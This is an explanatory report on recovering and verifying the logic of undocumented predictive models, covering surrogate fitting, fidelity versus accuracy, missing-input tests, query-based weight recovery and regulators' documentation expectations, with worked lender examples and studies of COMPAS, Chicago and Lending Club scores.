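# Recovering the logic of undocumented predictive models and checking it with their owners

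## Undocumented models and what recovery aims at

A predictive model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into an estimate, usually a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a tax return understates income. Banks, schools and government agencies rely on these estimates, but for some models nobody can adequately explain how the estimate is produced. These models are opaque, meaning that their rules for turning inputs into outputs are not available in a form people can read, whether because the rules are too complex, a company keeps them secret or the documentation is gone.

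Recovering the logic of an opaque model means using the remaining evidence to infer what the model takes in and what it computes. That evidence may be a file of old scores, a chance to try new cases, or the code itself. The investigator writes the result down as a recovered specification, a set of testable claims about the model that also marks where the account is uncertain. The investigator then checks the specification with the model's owner, meaning the organisation responsible for the model and the staff who maintain it, and with other stakeholders such as users, subject experts and the people whom the model scores. Much of this resembles reverse engineering old software, but a fitting procedure produced many of the numbers inside a predictive model from data, so there may never have been anyone who could explain why a given number has the value it does.

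### How the account goes missing

Often nobody has documented how a model works. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found a mild case of missing documentation at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which was piloting an AI method of choosing tax returns for research audits. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS had not finished documenting which modelling options its staff had considered, how they had set the risk levels, or how to split the data when running the models. The IRS filled these gaps by August 2025. Its staff had also begun developing a process for validating the models but put it on hold because of competing priorities.

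One reason for such gaps is lack of time. Another is that the people best able to document a model have the least need for the documentation. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, notes that developers and users who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it. The missing documentation causes problems later for whoever inherits the model.

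GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, citing officials, that the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who supported AI work between January and May 2025, about a tenth of the unit's staff. Most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. Senior officials said the agency lost institutional knowledge when AI leaders left. Other officials found it hard to answer questions about existing contracts because the procurement staff who knew the technical details had gone. GAO names no model that became inexplicable as a result, and the IRS later rehired some of the staff, so the figures are evidence that the agency risked losing the ability to explain its models, not that it did.

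Files also disappear when an organisation changes systems or a supplier closes. The 2011 bank guidance advises banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case a vendor goes out of business. Even where the code survives, it may be hard to understand. The IRS's Business Master File runs on a coding language about 60 years old, and the agency has been building AI tools to read its legacy code and describe what it does.

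The Houston school district never had an account of how its model worked. From 2011 it rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. SAS treated the algorithms as trade secrets, much as the company Northpointe did with COMPAS, its score for the risk of reoffending, and would not disclose them even to the district. The district neither verified the scores nor hired anyone to do so, and it ended teachers' contracts on the basis of scores its own staff could not have calculated or checked. When teachers sued, their expert had far more access to the code than any individual teacher but still could not reproduce the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go forward.

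### Four things to recover

An invented example helps to keep apart the things that an investigator may be after. A small lender's application form asks for monthly income (I), monthly debt payments (D), missed payments in the past two years (L), months in the current job (M) and postcode. The model computes

r = 2 − 4 × (D / I) − 0.5 × L + 0.01 × min(M, 60)

and the software reports a score of 600 + 50r, rounded to a whole number. Where the applicant leaves M blank, the software fills in 24. The lender approves applications that score 620 or more, sends those between 580 and 619 to a loan officer and declines the rest, except that branch managers may approve a long-standing customer whatever the score. The file that explained all this is lost.

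Part of recovery is listing the inputs the model uses. The model here uses four of the five fields on the form. Postcode has no effect, though average scores will differ between postcodes because incomes do. Income and debt matter only through their ratio, so an applicant who doubles both keeps the same score, and months in the job stop mattering after 60. A score can also depend on other people's data. A Houston teacher's score depended on a comparison with pupils across the state, and the district warned that correcting one teacher's data would mean reanalysing the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report.

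The function that turns inputs into a score (the weights, the ratio and the cap at 60) is separate from the inputs. Someone may know every input and nothing about the function. That was roughly the situation in Houston, where everyone knew that test scores were an input.

The processing around the function consists of filling in missing values (imputation), rescaling, cut-offs and manual overrides. It is easy to overlook and can decide a case. An applicant with an income of 4,000, debt payments of 1,200, one missed payment and six months in the job scores 618 and goes to the loan officer. If the same applicant leaves the job question blank, the score is 627 and the lender approves the loan. An investigator who had recovered the formula for r perfectly would still miss this. The Houston system had similar processing, which was public even though the core was secret. Software divided the raw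 score by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, and sorted the result into five ratings with boundaries at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The teachers' expert observed that −2.01 and −1.99 do not differ meaningfully, yet they put two teachers in different categories.

The remaining thing to recover is intent, meaning what the designers wanted the model to do and why they built it as they did. The model's behaviour cannot settle this. For example, the designers may have capped tenure at 60 months because longer tenure did not help to predict repayment, because they wanted to limit the disadvantage to younger applicants, or because an old database could not hold a larger number. Each reason leads to the same formula, and therefore to the same score for every possible applicant, so an investigator who had tried every input would still have no basis for choosing between them. The problem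 is most serious for faults, because a fault is a gap between what a model does and what someone meant it to do, and behaviour shows only what it does. The 24 for a blank field could be a considered average or a value that a programmer typed in for testing and forgot.

A model's behaviour can be used to check what people say about it. If a former manager recalls that the model ignored missed payments, but its scores change with them, the recollection is wrong about the model, though it may still be a true account of what the manager asked for. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a case with the same distinction. In the 1970s and 1980s St George's, a London medical school, screened applicants with a program that had no information on their ethnicity but still lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities, based on surnames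 and places of birth. An analyst could establish that effect from inputs and outputs, but would need minutes, letters and memories to learn whether anyone wanted it. Such evidence can be scarce. GAO found that over a quarter of the 126 AI projects on the IRS's 2025 inventory had no entry for how the project was to benefit the agency.

### Three levels of access and two kinds of probing

How much of this an investigator can recover depends heavily on access. At the lowest level, the investigator has only score records, which are past inputs and the model's outputs for them, and cannot run the model again. These records cover only the cases that happened to arrive. If the lender's customers were mostly people with more than five years in their jobs, months in the job will look irrelevant. If every past applicant filled in the field, the records will contain no evidence of the 24.

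With query access, the investigator can submit chosen inputs and see the outputs, but not the code. Three versions of one applicant that differ only in months in the job are enough to suggest the cap, because the score rises by six points between 48 and 60 months and is the same at 72. The investigator can then leave the field blank and look for the number of months that gives the same score, which is near 24. Because of rounding, finding the exact figure takes a few more applicants.

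An investigator with access to the code or weights can read the model directly. The lender's code, for example, contains the expression min(M, 60). If the lender had used a neural network instead, the investigator would have thousands of unlabelled numbers, which would not by themselves explain the model. The other levels of access are still useful even when the code is readable, because the code does not include the branch managers' overrides. Those appear only in the records of decisions, where some approved customers have scores below 580.

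"Probing" has two meanings in this field. In input probing, the investigator changes inputs in a planned way and watches how the output changes, as with the job field. This requires only query access. A representation probe is a small model that the investigator trains to predict some property from a neural network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Suppose that the lender does switch to a network, and that a probe can predict from the activations whether an applicant is under 25, although the form never asks for age. This would show that the network contains information about age, presumably by way of months in the job, but not that the score depends on that information.

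### Fidelity and accuracy

Investigators often express what they have found as a surrogate, a simpler, readable model fitted to reproduce the opaque model's outputs. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish a surrogate's accuracy, which is how well it predicts unseen cases, from its fidelity, which is how well it imitates the opaque model. The same statistics can measure both, but fidelity compares the surrogate's predictions with the opaque model's outputs instead of the true outcomes.

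Suppose the lender once ran a trial in which it lent to 1,000 applicants regardless of score, so it knows who repaid. A score of 620 or more counts as a prediction of repayment. An investigator proposes a short rule that uses only the debt ratio and missed payments. It gives the same prediction as the model for 940 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity on that set is 94 per cent. The model predicted correctly for 800 borrowers and the rule for 810. In the 60 cases where they disagree, the rule is right about repayment 35 times and the model 25, but the rule is wrong all 60 times as a description of the model. An investigator who tunes a surrogate to match what borrowers did, rather than what the model predicted, will tend to produce a more accurate model that describes the existing one less well. An investigator can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a high-fidelity surrogate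 predicts repayment well, when it may be reproducing the errors of a bad model.

Sources differ in what they mean by "accuracy". In the Houston opinion, the court used the word to mean that a score was calculated correctly, by the vendor's own method and from the right data. It treated whether the score measures teaching effectiveness as a separate question. The distinction is sound, but this report uses "accuracy" for the second question.

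### What US bank regulators expect

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new text as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable. The agencies state that it sets no prescriptive requirements and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC's bulletin issuing the same text, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

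SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as too new and fast-moving. A later OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) is aimed mainly at those systems. SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, but its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The invented lender's formula would probably count as a model if someone had estimated its weights from data. It is less clear that the filled-in 24 or the cut-offs would. The 2011 definition expressly included the component that delivers data and assumptions to a model and the one that turns its estimates into business information.

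The passage on documentation is much shorter in the 2026 guidance than in the 2011 version. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that without adequate documentation the management of model risk "will be ineffective". Adequate documentation had to be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The agencies made developers responsible for keeping the documents up to date and told banks to provide incentives for the work. The 2026 passage is two sentences long. It says that adequate documentation "helps to support" effective management of model risk, and mentions its use in continuing operations, tracking recommendations and repairing models. It no longer says that an unfamiliar reader should be able to understand the model, which was the closest the old text came to a test of whether an account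 of a model is good enough. Some of the substance remains elsewhere in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to the letter, where validation includes documenting a model's design, its key assumptions and the choice of data.

Both versions call for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective and competent people with enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. These people can't object to what the lender does with a blank field, for example, unless someone can state what that is. The 2011 text also warns that users are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage, which limits how far they can be relied on to find errors.

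The agencies accept in SR 26-2 that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a vendor's model that it would have for its own, but they hold that the same principles apply. They say sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design and development data, monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. Comparing outputs with outcomes tests accuracy, so a vendor's model could pass for years while the bank remained unable to say which inputs drive the score. In 2011 the regulators gave more specific advice for banks without the code, which was to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, another term for input probing. That advice assumes that the bank can run the model.

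## Working from past scores when the model cannot be queried

An investigator who has only score records can still answer some questions reliably, such as whether the model scores one group of people lower than another. This requires comparing the two groups' recorded scores, so the file need not contain every input to the model. However, a small sample can give the wrong answer. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending among people on parole in the US state of Georgia. When the true gap between Black and White parolees in the rate of high-risk predictions was seven percentage points, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people showed the gap in the wrong direction, as did a quarter of samples of 500. Synthetic records, which some owners supply to protect privacy, did worse in these simulations and tended to hide gaps that existed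 in the real data.

Finding out which inputs produced the scores, and how, is harder. The usual approach is to fit a surrogate model to the records and see which inputs it uses. The main danger is that the records lack an input the opaque model used. The owner may have deleted a column for privacy, or the file may come from a county or a court rather than the owner. Zaccour and colleagues point out that an auditor can see that a sample is small or that fields are blank, but can hardly allow for a missing column when nobody has disclosed the list of inputs. When the simulated auditors ran the model on incomplete data, losing one important input could be enough to mislead them, usually into underestimating the gap between groups.

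### How a proxy takes the place of an input

In the invented lender's formula, each missed payment lowers the score by 25 points. Suppose the records cover 100 existing customers, half with one missed payment and half with none, who are otherwise alike. The file also records whether the lender sent each customer a reminder letter, but the model does not use this information. Of the 50 customers with a missed payment, 45 got a letter, and so did 5 of the 50 without one.

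With both columns in the data, it is easy to see that the score is 25 points lower for customers with a missed payment, whether or not they got a letter. If the missed-payments column is removed, the letter appears to lower the score. Of the 50 customers with a letter, 45 lost 25 points, so their average loss is 22.5. Of the 50 without a letter, 5 lost 25 points, so their average loss is 2.5. The best-fitting model therefore has a 20-point penalty for receiving a letter. It accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in the scores, and nothing in the remaining data contradicts it. But the lender's model does not penalise letters, so a customer who persuaded the lender to delete the record of the letter would gain nothing.

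A closer proxy is harder to detect. If the letters matched the missed payments exactly, a 25-point penalty for letters would fit every score. Even having both columns would not help, because a penalty of 25 points for a missed payment, 25 points for a letter, or 12.5 points for each would all reproduce the same scores. More records would help only if they included customers for whom the two columns differ.

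### Fitting two models of the same form

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for use with a file that records each person's score from the opaque model, their later outcome, and some or all of the model's inputs. The records need not be the model's training data.

The investigator begins by fitting a surrogate to the scores. The fitting procedure minimises the average squared difference between the two sets of scores:

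L(S, Ŝ) = (1/T) Σₜ (S(xᵗ) − Ŝ(xᵗ))²

Here T is the number of records, xᵗ stands for the inputs in record t, S is the opaque model's score, and Ŝ is the surrogate's score.

The investigator then fits an outcome model to the same records and inputs, this time to predict what happened. The outcome O is 1 if, say, the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and Ô is the predicted outcome. The loss is

L(O, Ô) = −(1/T) Σₜ [O(xᵗ) log P(Ô(xᵗ) = 1) + (1 − O(xᵗ)) log P(Ô(xᵗ) = 0)]

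which is largest when the model is confident and wrong. (Tan and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but a procedure that minimises the loss needs it.)

Both models have the same additive form:

g(y) = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The prediction is y, and h₀ is a constant. Each curve hᵢ gives one input's contribution at each of its values, and the optional terms hᵢⱼ cover pairs of inputs that act together. The function g leaves scores unchanged but converts probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that contributions can add up without limit. Fitted to the lender's scores, the curve for months in the job would rise up to 60 and then go flat, revealing the cap. Income and debt would need a pair term, because no sum of two separate curves equals their ratio.

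Because the two models share a form, the investigator can subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's, which there is no obvious way to do with two neural networks. A gap between the curves suggests that the opaque model treats the input in a way the outcomes don't justify. Tan and colleagues also take agreement between the curves as a sign that the surrogate is faithful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the records lack an input that affects both the scores and the outcomes, a proxy for it will bend both curves in the same direction.

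The comparison makes sense only if scores and outcomes are on a common scale, so the investigator may have to calibrate the scores before fitting the surrogate. For example, a Chicago police score was almost unrelated to the outcome below about 350 but rose steeply with it above that. This may be because the records differed from the training data, or because the score's makers stretched part of the scale on purpose. Tan and colleagues corrected for this by learning a transformation that preserves people's ranking but makes the score linear in the log-odds of the outcome. They applied it to two of the four scores they studied, since the other two were already nearly linear. The correction assumes that the original score was well calibrated. If it was not, the transformation hides a real fault, so a recovered specification should record the transformation alongside the curves.

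Some gaps between the curves will be noise. To estimate how much, Tan and colleagues split the records repeatedly into training, validation and test sets, trained both models on each split, and measured how far the curves moved. Where sᵢ and oᵢ are the contributions of input i in the surrogate and the outcome model, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is

mean(sᵢ − oᵢ) ± 1.96 × √(Var(sᵢ) + Var(oᵢ) − 2Cov(sᵢ, oᵢ))

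The covariance term accounts for both models being trained on the same people. The variance estimate tends to be too large, which makes false alarms less likely. However, each interval applies to a single point, such as age 50, not the whole curve, so someone who checks dozens of ages may still find a gap by chance.

### Two checks against known answers

Tan and colleagues tried the method on a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula gives three points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops from 2012 with it and fitted the surrogate to records with 40 inputs. The surrogate recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and assigned zero to the other inputs. The procedure therefore worked as it should, but the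 case was easy because the formula was additive, the records contained all its inputs, and the scores had no noise.

The Chicago score was a harder test. According to the official description of the data, *Strategic Subject List*, it ran from 0 to 500 and reflected a person's probability of being involved in a shooting as victim or offender. It used eight attributes, including age at the latest arrest and the number of times the person had been shot, but not race or sex. The released file had 16 inputs, and Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all of them. Its curves were flat for the eight inputs that the police said they had not used, and not flat for the other eight. The outcome model did give weight to the unused inputs, so they carried information about shootings, and a poor method could easily have attributed part of the score to them. The surrogate could be checked only against the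 owner's statement, not the code, but their agreement on all 16 inputs would be a strange coincidence if either were wrong.

A surrogate can use the right inputs and still get the function wrong. Tan and colleagues compared their additive surrogate with a linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is flexible but hard to interpret. The table gives each model's typical error in reproducing the scores, measured as root mean squared error.

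| Score (range) | Straight-line | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The forest did clearly better than the additive models on the Chicago score, so the police's model probably combined its inputs in a way that the curves left out.

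### What the method found on COMPAS and Lending Club

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS records through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. The surrogate and the outcome model agreed closely on how risk varied with the number of prior offences, and with age between 20 and 70. They disagreed about people over 70 and about 18- and 19-year-olds, to whom the surrogate assigned low risk although their risk was the highest of any age based on outcomes. Compared with the outcomes, the surrogate overestimated risk for African Americans and women and underestimated it for Caucasians and men.

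Tan and colleagues offer several possible explanations for such gaps and do not choose between them. Only 3 per cent of the people in the file were aged 18 to 20, and 0.5 per cent were over 70, so the curves are least certain at the ages where they differ most. COMPAS may also be too simple to represent how youth interacts with other factors, such as the type of charge. On race, the outcomes may reflect past discrimination, which would make them a poor standard.

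Missing inputs are a more basic problem for the curve on race. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists criminal associates and drug involvement among the main factors in the general risk score, and vocational and educational problems among those in the violence score, but does not list race for either. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker attempted a separate reconstruction from an enlarged version of the same data. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. They warn that if age is correlated with the missing answers, a model fitted to the remaining columns will use age to make up for them. Race could stand in for those answers too, just as the reminder letters stood in for missed payments. The curve is therefore evidence that scores differed by race among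 people who looked alike in the available columns, but not that race was an input.

Tan and colleagues used data that Lending Club, an online lender, published on its loans from 2007 to 2011. The straight-line model reproduced the company's scores much less accurately than the additive one, which suggests that some inputs have curved effects. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later loans. The surrogate showed a much smaller difference between the two periods. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its model cautiously and with a delay.

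That is plausible, but nobody had a known answer to check it against. Lending Club also said that it refreshed its models periodically, so five years of scores may have come from several models. A surrogate fitted to all of them describes a blend that may not match any model Lending Club used. Investigators with old records should ask when the model changed, or fit each period separately and see whether the curves change.

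### Testing for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues also proposed a test for whether the records lack an important input. For each person, the investigator measures the surrogate's error in predicting the score and the outcome model's error in predicting what happened, then checks whether the two errors are correlated.

Suppose the lender's records don't show missed payments and have no good proxy for them. For customers who missed payments, the surrogate will predict scores that are too high, and the outcome model will overestimate their chance of repaying. Both models will therefore tend to make large errors about the same people. If no such input is missing, there is less reason to expect the errors to coincide.

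On COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 (a 95 per cent interval), and two other measures of correlation gave similar figures. It was indistinguishable from zero for Lending Club and stop-and-frisk, and zero or very close to it for Chicago. The conclusion about COMPAS is almost certainly right, given the inputs described in Northpointe's guide. Varying the amount of training data also supports it. With 1,000 people, the surrogate's typical error on COMPAS was 2.1 points. Adding 3,000 people to the full training data reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of records was not the main problem. The stop-and-frisk result is weaker evidence, because the surrogate made almost no errors there that could have been correlated with anything.

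The test can miss an input for two reasons. First, the input may affect the score without predicting the outcome. Suppose the lender had penalised certain postcodes, but people there repaid as often as anyone else. Without the postcode column, the surrogate would make large errors for these people but the outcome model would not, so the correlation would stay near zero. This is a serious gap, because an arbitrary penalty of that kind is what an investigator would most want to find. The surrogate's poor fidelity might still show that an input is missing. Second, the records may contain a close proxy for the missing input. Both models then use the proxy and neither makes large errors, so the test finds nothing even though the account of the model is wrong.

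The test can also give a false alarm. If two inputs interact both in the opaque model and in the world, and the additive form has no term for the pair, both additive models will be wrong about the same people even though no column is missing. Trying a more flexible model can help check for this. On COMPAS, the random forest did no better than the additive surrogate, so missing inputs are the likelier explanation. A positive result does not show which input is missing or how much it matters. Because outcomes are yes or no, even a good outcome model makes many large errors by chance, which weakens the correlation.

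### When different accounts fit equally well

Correlated inputs cause trouble even if the records contain all of them. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated an audit by the news outlet The Markup of how Amazon ranks products. Neither team could query Amazon's system, so each trained copies of it on listings collected from the site and examined those. Rawal and colleagues built five copies, which predicted between 69 and 72 per cent of cases correctly. They applied SHAP, a common method that scores inputs by how much changing them shifts a model's output. In one copy, a random forest with The Markup's settings, the most important input was whether the brand belonged to Amazon, followed by product reviews. Another copy, a random forest with default settings, was equally accurate but gave different importances, so Amazon could have countered either finding by pointing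 to the other copy.

Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs no copy. They fit one additive model directly to the recorded outputs C(x), and during fitting they randomly leave out some of the inputs, so that the model has to give a reasonable estimate from any subset J:

C(x) ≈ F(Σⱼ∈J fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

Here G is the best guess with no information, F converts the sum into a probability when the output is a category, and fⱼ is how much knowing the value of input j should shift the guess. On the Amazon data, brand was again the most important input, but whether Amazon itself sold the product was also important, which the copies had not shown.

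This removes the dispute over which copy to use, but it does not identify which inputs the system uses. With the lender's 100 customers and both columns in the file, leaving out each column half the time would give a penalty of about 20 points for a missed payment and 12 for a letter, although the model ignores letters. The method shares credit between an input and its proxy because both help to predict the score. Rawal and colleagues intend this, and consider it an advantage that their method can explain outputs by things that are not inputs. The method suits a regulator who wants to know which products Amazon's ranking favours, but it is misleading as a way to list a model's inputs.

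Another response is to report a range for the model's reliance on each input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures reliance by shuffling an input's column among people and calculating how many times larger the model's error becomes. A value of 1 means no reliance. The investigator then considers every model of a chosen type whose error is within a set margin of the best, and reports the lowest and highest reliance among them. If two inputs carry the same information, some good models will rely on one and some on the other, so the range will be wide, which fairly reflects what the records can establish. The range does not account for inputs missing from the file.

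### Inputs that define the label

Score records can also reveal that a model was mistakenly given the measurements used to calculate its labels, the answers it is supposed to predict. In medicine, labels often come from a formula applied to measurements, and a model that has the same measurements as inputs can learn the formula and nothing else. It will do extremely well in tests but fail on patients for whom those measurements are unavailable.

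*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) demonstrated this with data on 620 intensive-care patients. The label was the liver part of the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The liver score depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. It is 0 for levels up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, 1 up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9, and 4 above that.

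In the first step of their procedure, the investigator picks the inputs most strongly correlated with the label, fits additive models to different combinations of them, and looks for the simplest model that fits almost perfectly. The measure of fit is the share of variation explained, which is 0 per cent for a model that always predicts the average and 100 per cent for a perfect one. In the second step, the investigator adds the other inputs back and checks whether their curves go flat. They should if the chosen inputs define the label, whereas if the chosen inputs are only strong predictors, the others will still explain some of the variation.

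A model using bilirubin alone fitted the labels at 100 per cent, and its curve stepped at the thresholds in the definition. The curves for the other four inputs were flat when the model included bilirubin. Removing bilirubin made all four appear to matter, but the fit fell to 26 per cent.

The same procedure works on an opaque model if the investigator uses the model's predictions in place of the labels. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on 43 inputs, including bilirubin, and it was right on 97 per cent of the test data. An additive surrogate fitted the network's predictions at 99 per cent using bilirubin alone, and at 40 per cent using other inputs. When they withheld bilirubin from the trained network, it predicted a score of 0 in 99.7 per cent of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3 per cent, about the same as always predicting 0.

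The 40 per cent result also shows how misleading a missing column can be. An investigator whose file lacked bilirubin would have seen curves suggesting that platelets, urine output and other measurements each contributed to the score. The network made little use of any of them, and the low fit would have been the only warning.

A model may depend on a single input for good reasons, so a near-perfect fit from one input does not prove that someone made this mistake. The investigator also needs to know how the labels were produced, which usually means asking the owner. The procedure can also miss part of a definition. Hagmann and colleagues applied it to a sepsis label that requires both a suspected infection and a total SOFA score of at least 2. It identified the infection condition, with a fit of 98 per cent when infection was included and 6 per cent when it was not, but the curve for the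 SOFA score was flat. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so the second condition made a difference in very few cases.

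## Choosing queries when the model can be run

An investigator who can run the model can settle questions that records leave open. In the lender's file of 100 customers, reminder letters and missed payments nearly always occurred together, so the records couldn't show which one the model penalized. The investigator can test this by submitting the same applicant twice, changing only whether a letter was sent. The score stays the same, so the model ignores letters. A second pair of queries that differ only in missed payments shows the 25-point penalty. Correlations in past data don't affect these tests, because the investigator decides which inputs vary together. However, the investigator must be able to set the input being tested. If the software retrieves data itself, such as a credit file under the applicant's name, the investigator may be unable to vary that data or may not know it exists.

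### Solving for the weights of a logistic model

For some models, chosen queries recover the whole function. A logistic model turns d inputs into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d))

Here b is a constant called the intercept, and each input x has a weight w. Rearranging gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

The left side is the log-odds, which the investigator can calculate from the probability the model returns. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the intercept b), so it takes d + 1 queries to solve for them, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. The simplest choice is one query with every input at zero, which gives b, and then d queries that each set a single input to 1 and leave the rest at zero. Subtracting b from the log-odds for each of these d queries gives that input's weight.

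Suppose the intercept is −2 and the first weight is 0.8. With every input at zero, the model returns 0.1192, and the log-odds are −2. With the first input at 1, it returns 0.2315, and the log-odds are −1.2. The difference is 0.8, which is the first weight. If the software rounds probabilities to two decimals, the investigator sees 0.12 and 0.23. The log-odds of these rounded values are −1.992 and −1.208, so the estimated weight is about 0.78. Any true weight between about 0.71 and 0.86 could have produced the same two rounded numbers.

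A larger change in the input reduces the error. With the first input at 5, the model returns 0.88, and dividing the change in log-odds by 5 gives a weight of 0.797. But if the change is too large, the probability rounds to 1.00, as it does with the input at 10. The log-odds are then infinite, and the weight can't be calculated.

The investigator should also make a few more queries than the equations need. If the solved weights predict the model's outputs for the extra queries, the model is probably logistic. If they do not, the weights look exact but belong to a formula the model does not use.

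In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues presented this method as a threat to companies that sell predictions. They trained logistic models on public data, then recovered them with an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113. The copies classified every test input as the originals did. For models with more than two categories, rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals made no difference, while rounding to two or three made the copies worse.

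Recovery takes more queries if the model returns only a label, such as "approve" or "decline", instead of a probability. The investigator has to search for inputs where the label changes, which took Tramèr and colleagues about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many. Labels also don't reveal the scale of the weights. With the other inputs at zero, a model with intercept −2 and a weight of 0.8 on the first input reaches a probability of one half when that input is 2.5, and so does a model with intercept −4 and weight 1.6.

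### What later work extended this to

The equations for a neural network are nonlinear, so a solver has to search for a solution and may return a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues tested this approach on a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Their copy matched the original on 97 per cent of random inputs with one query per parameter, and on 99.99 per cent with five.

Later researchers used a different method for networks of ReLU units, which output zero until their weighted input becomes positive. The output of such a network follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, and then it bends. The investigator uses queries to find the bends, uses them to work out the weights of the first layer, and repeats the process for each deeper layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 version of this method recovered a network of 100,000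 parameters with about three million queries, but that in practice such methods stalled after the third layer. The paper's own version recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only output labels to recover networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, using between 5 billion and 106 billion queries for each network. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 per cent of test inputs. The networks classified small pictures of digits and clothing, but these inputs were random noise, so the figure does not show how often the copies agree with the originals on pictures.

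All this work assumes that the investigator knows the network's layout, can submit any numbers, and gets answers computed at high precision. Someone whose documentation is lost may not know the layout. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) also found that trained networks can contain units that almost never switch off, which makes extraction harder. A unit that never switches produces no bend, and the number of queries needed to catch a rare switch can grow exponentially with depth. The paper's workaround infers the effect of these units from the next layer, and the copy is right as long as the units stay on. Even a perfect extraction would leave the investigator with weights that still needed explaining, so extraction is not worth the effort for most undocumented networks.

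### Sweeps and bisection

When the form of the model is unknown, investigators usually start with a sweep, in which they change one input in steps, hold the others fixed and plot the output. A sweep of months in the job would reveal the lender's cap at 60.

If the output switches from one answer to another, bisection finds the cut-off with far fewer queries than a sweep through every value, which could take hundreds. Suppose a second lender's model takes a credit score between 300 and 850, and that it declines a certain applicant at 300 but approves the same applicant at 850. The lowest score it approves is one of 550 values. The investigator tries 575. If the model declines, the cut-off must be higher, which rules out half the range, and the investigator next tries the middle of what remains. Ten queries are always enough, because ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 values. *Activized Learning*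 (2011) gives the general result that, for a single threshold, log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels are as useful as m labels that the learner did not choose.

Bisection works only if there is one cut-off. The same work gives the example of an output that is positive only inside an interval. If the second lender sends people with scores from 710 to 719 for a fraud check, the answer is "no check" at both 300 and 850, so bisection cannot start. A sweep in steps of 50 would miss the band too. A sensible compromise is to sweep in moderate steps and bisect wherever neighbouring points give different answers. The recovered specification should then give the step size, since a band narrower than the step could still exist.

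Searches of this kind can also reveal hidden processing. Amazon's prediction service divided numeric inputs into bins and gave each bin its own weight, but did not disclose the bins' edges. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by searching along each input for points where the output jumped, then solved for the weights as before. Their copies matched the originals on every tested input.

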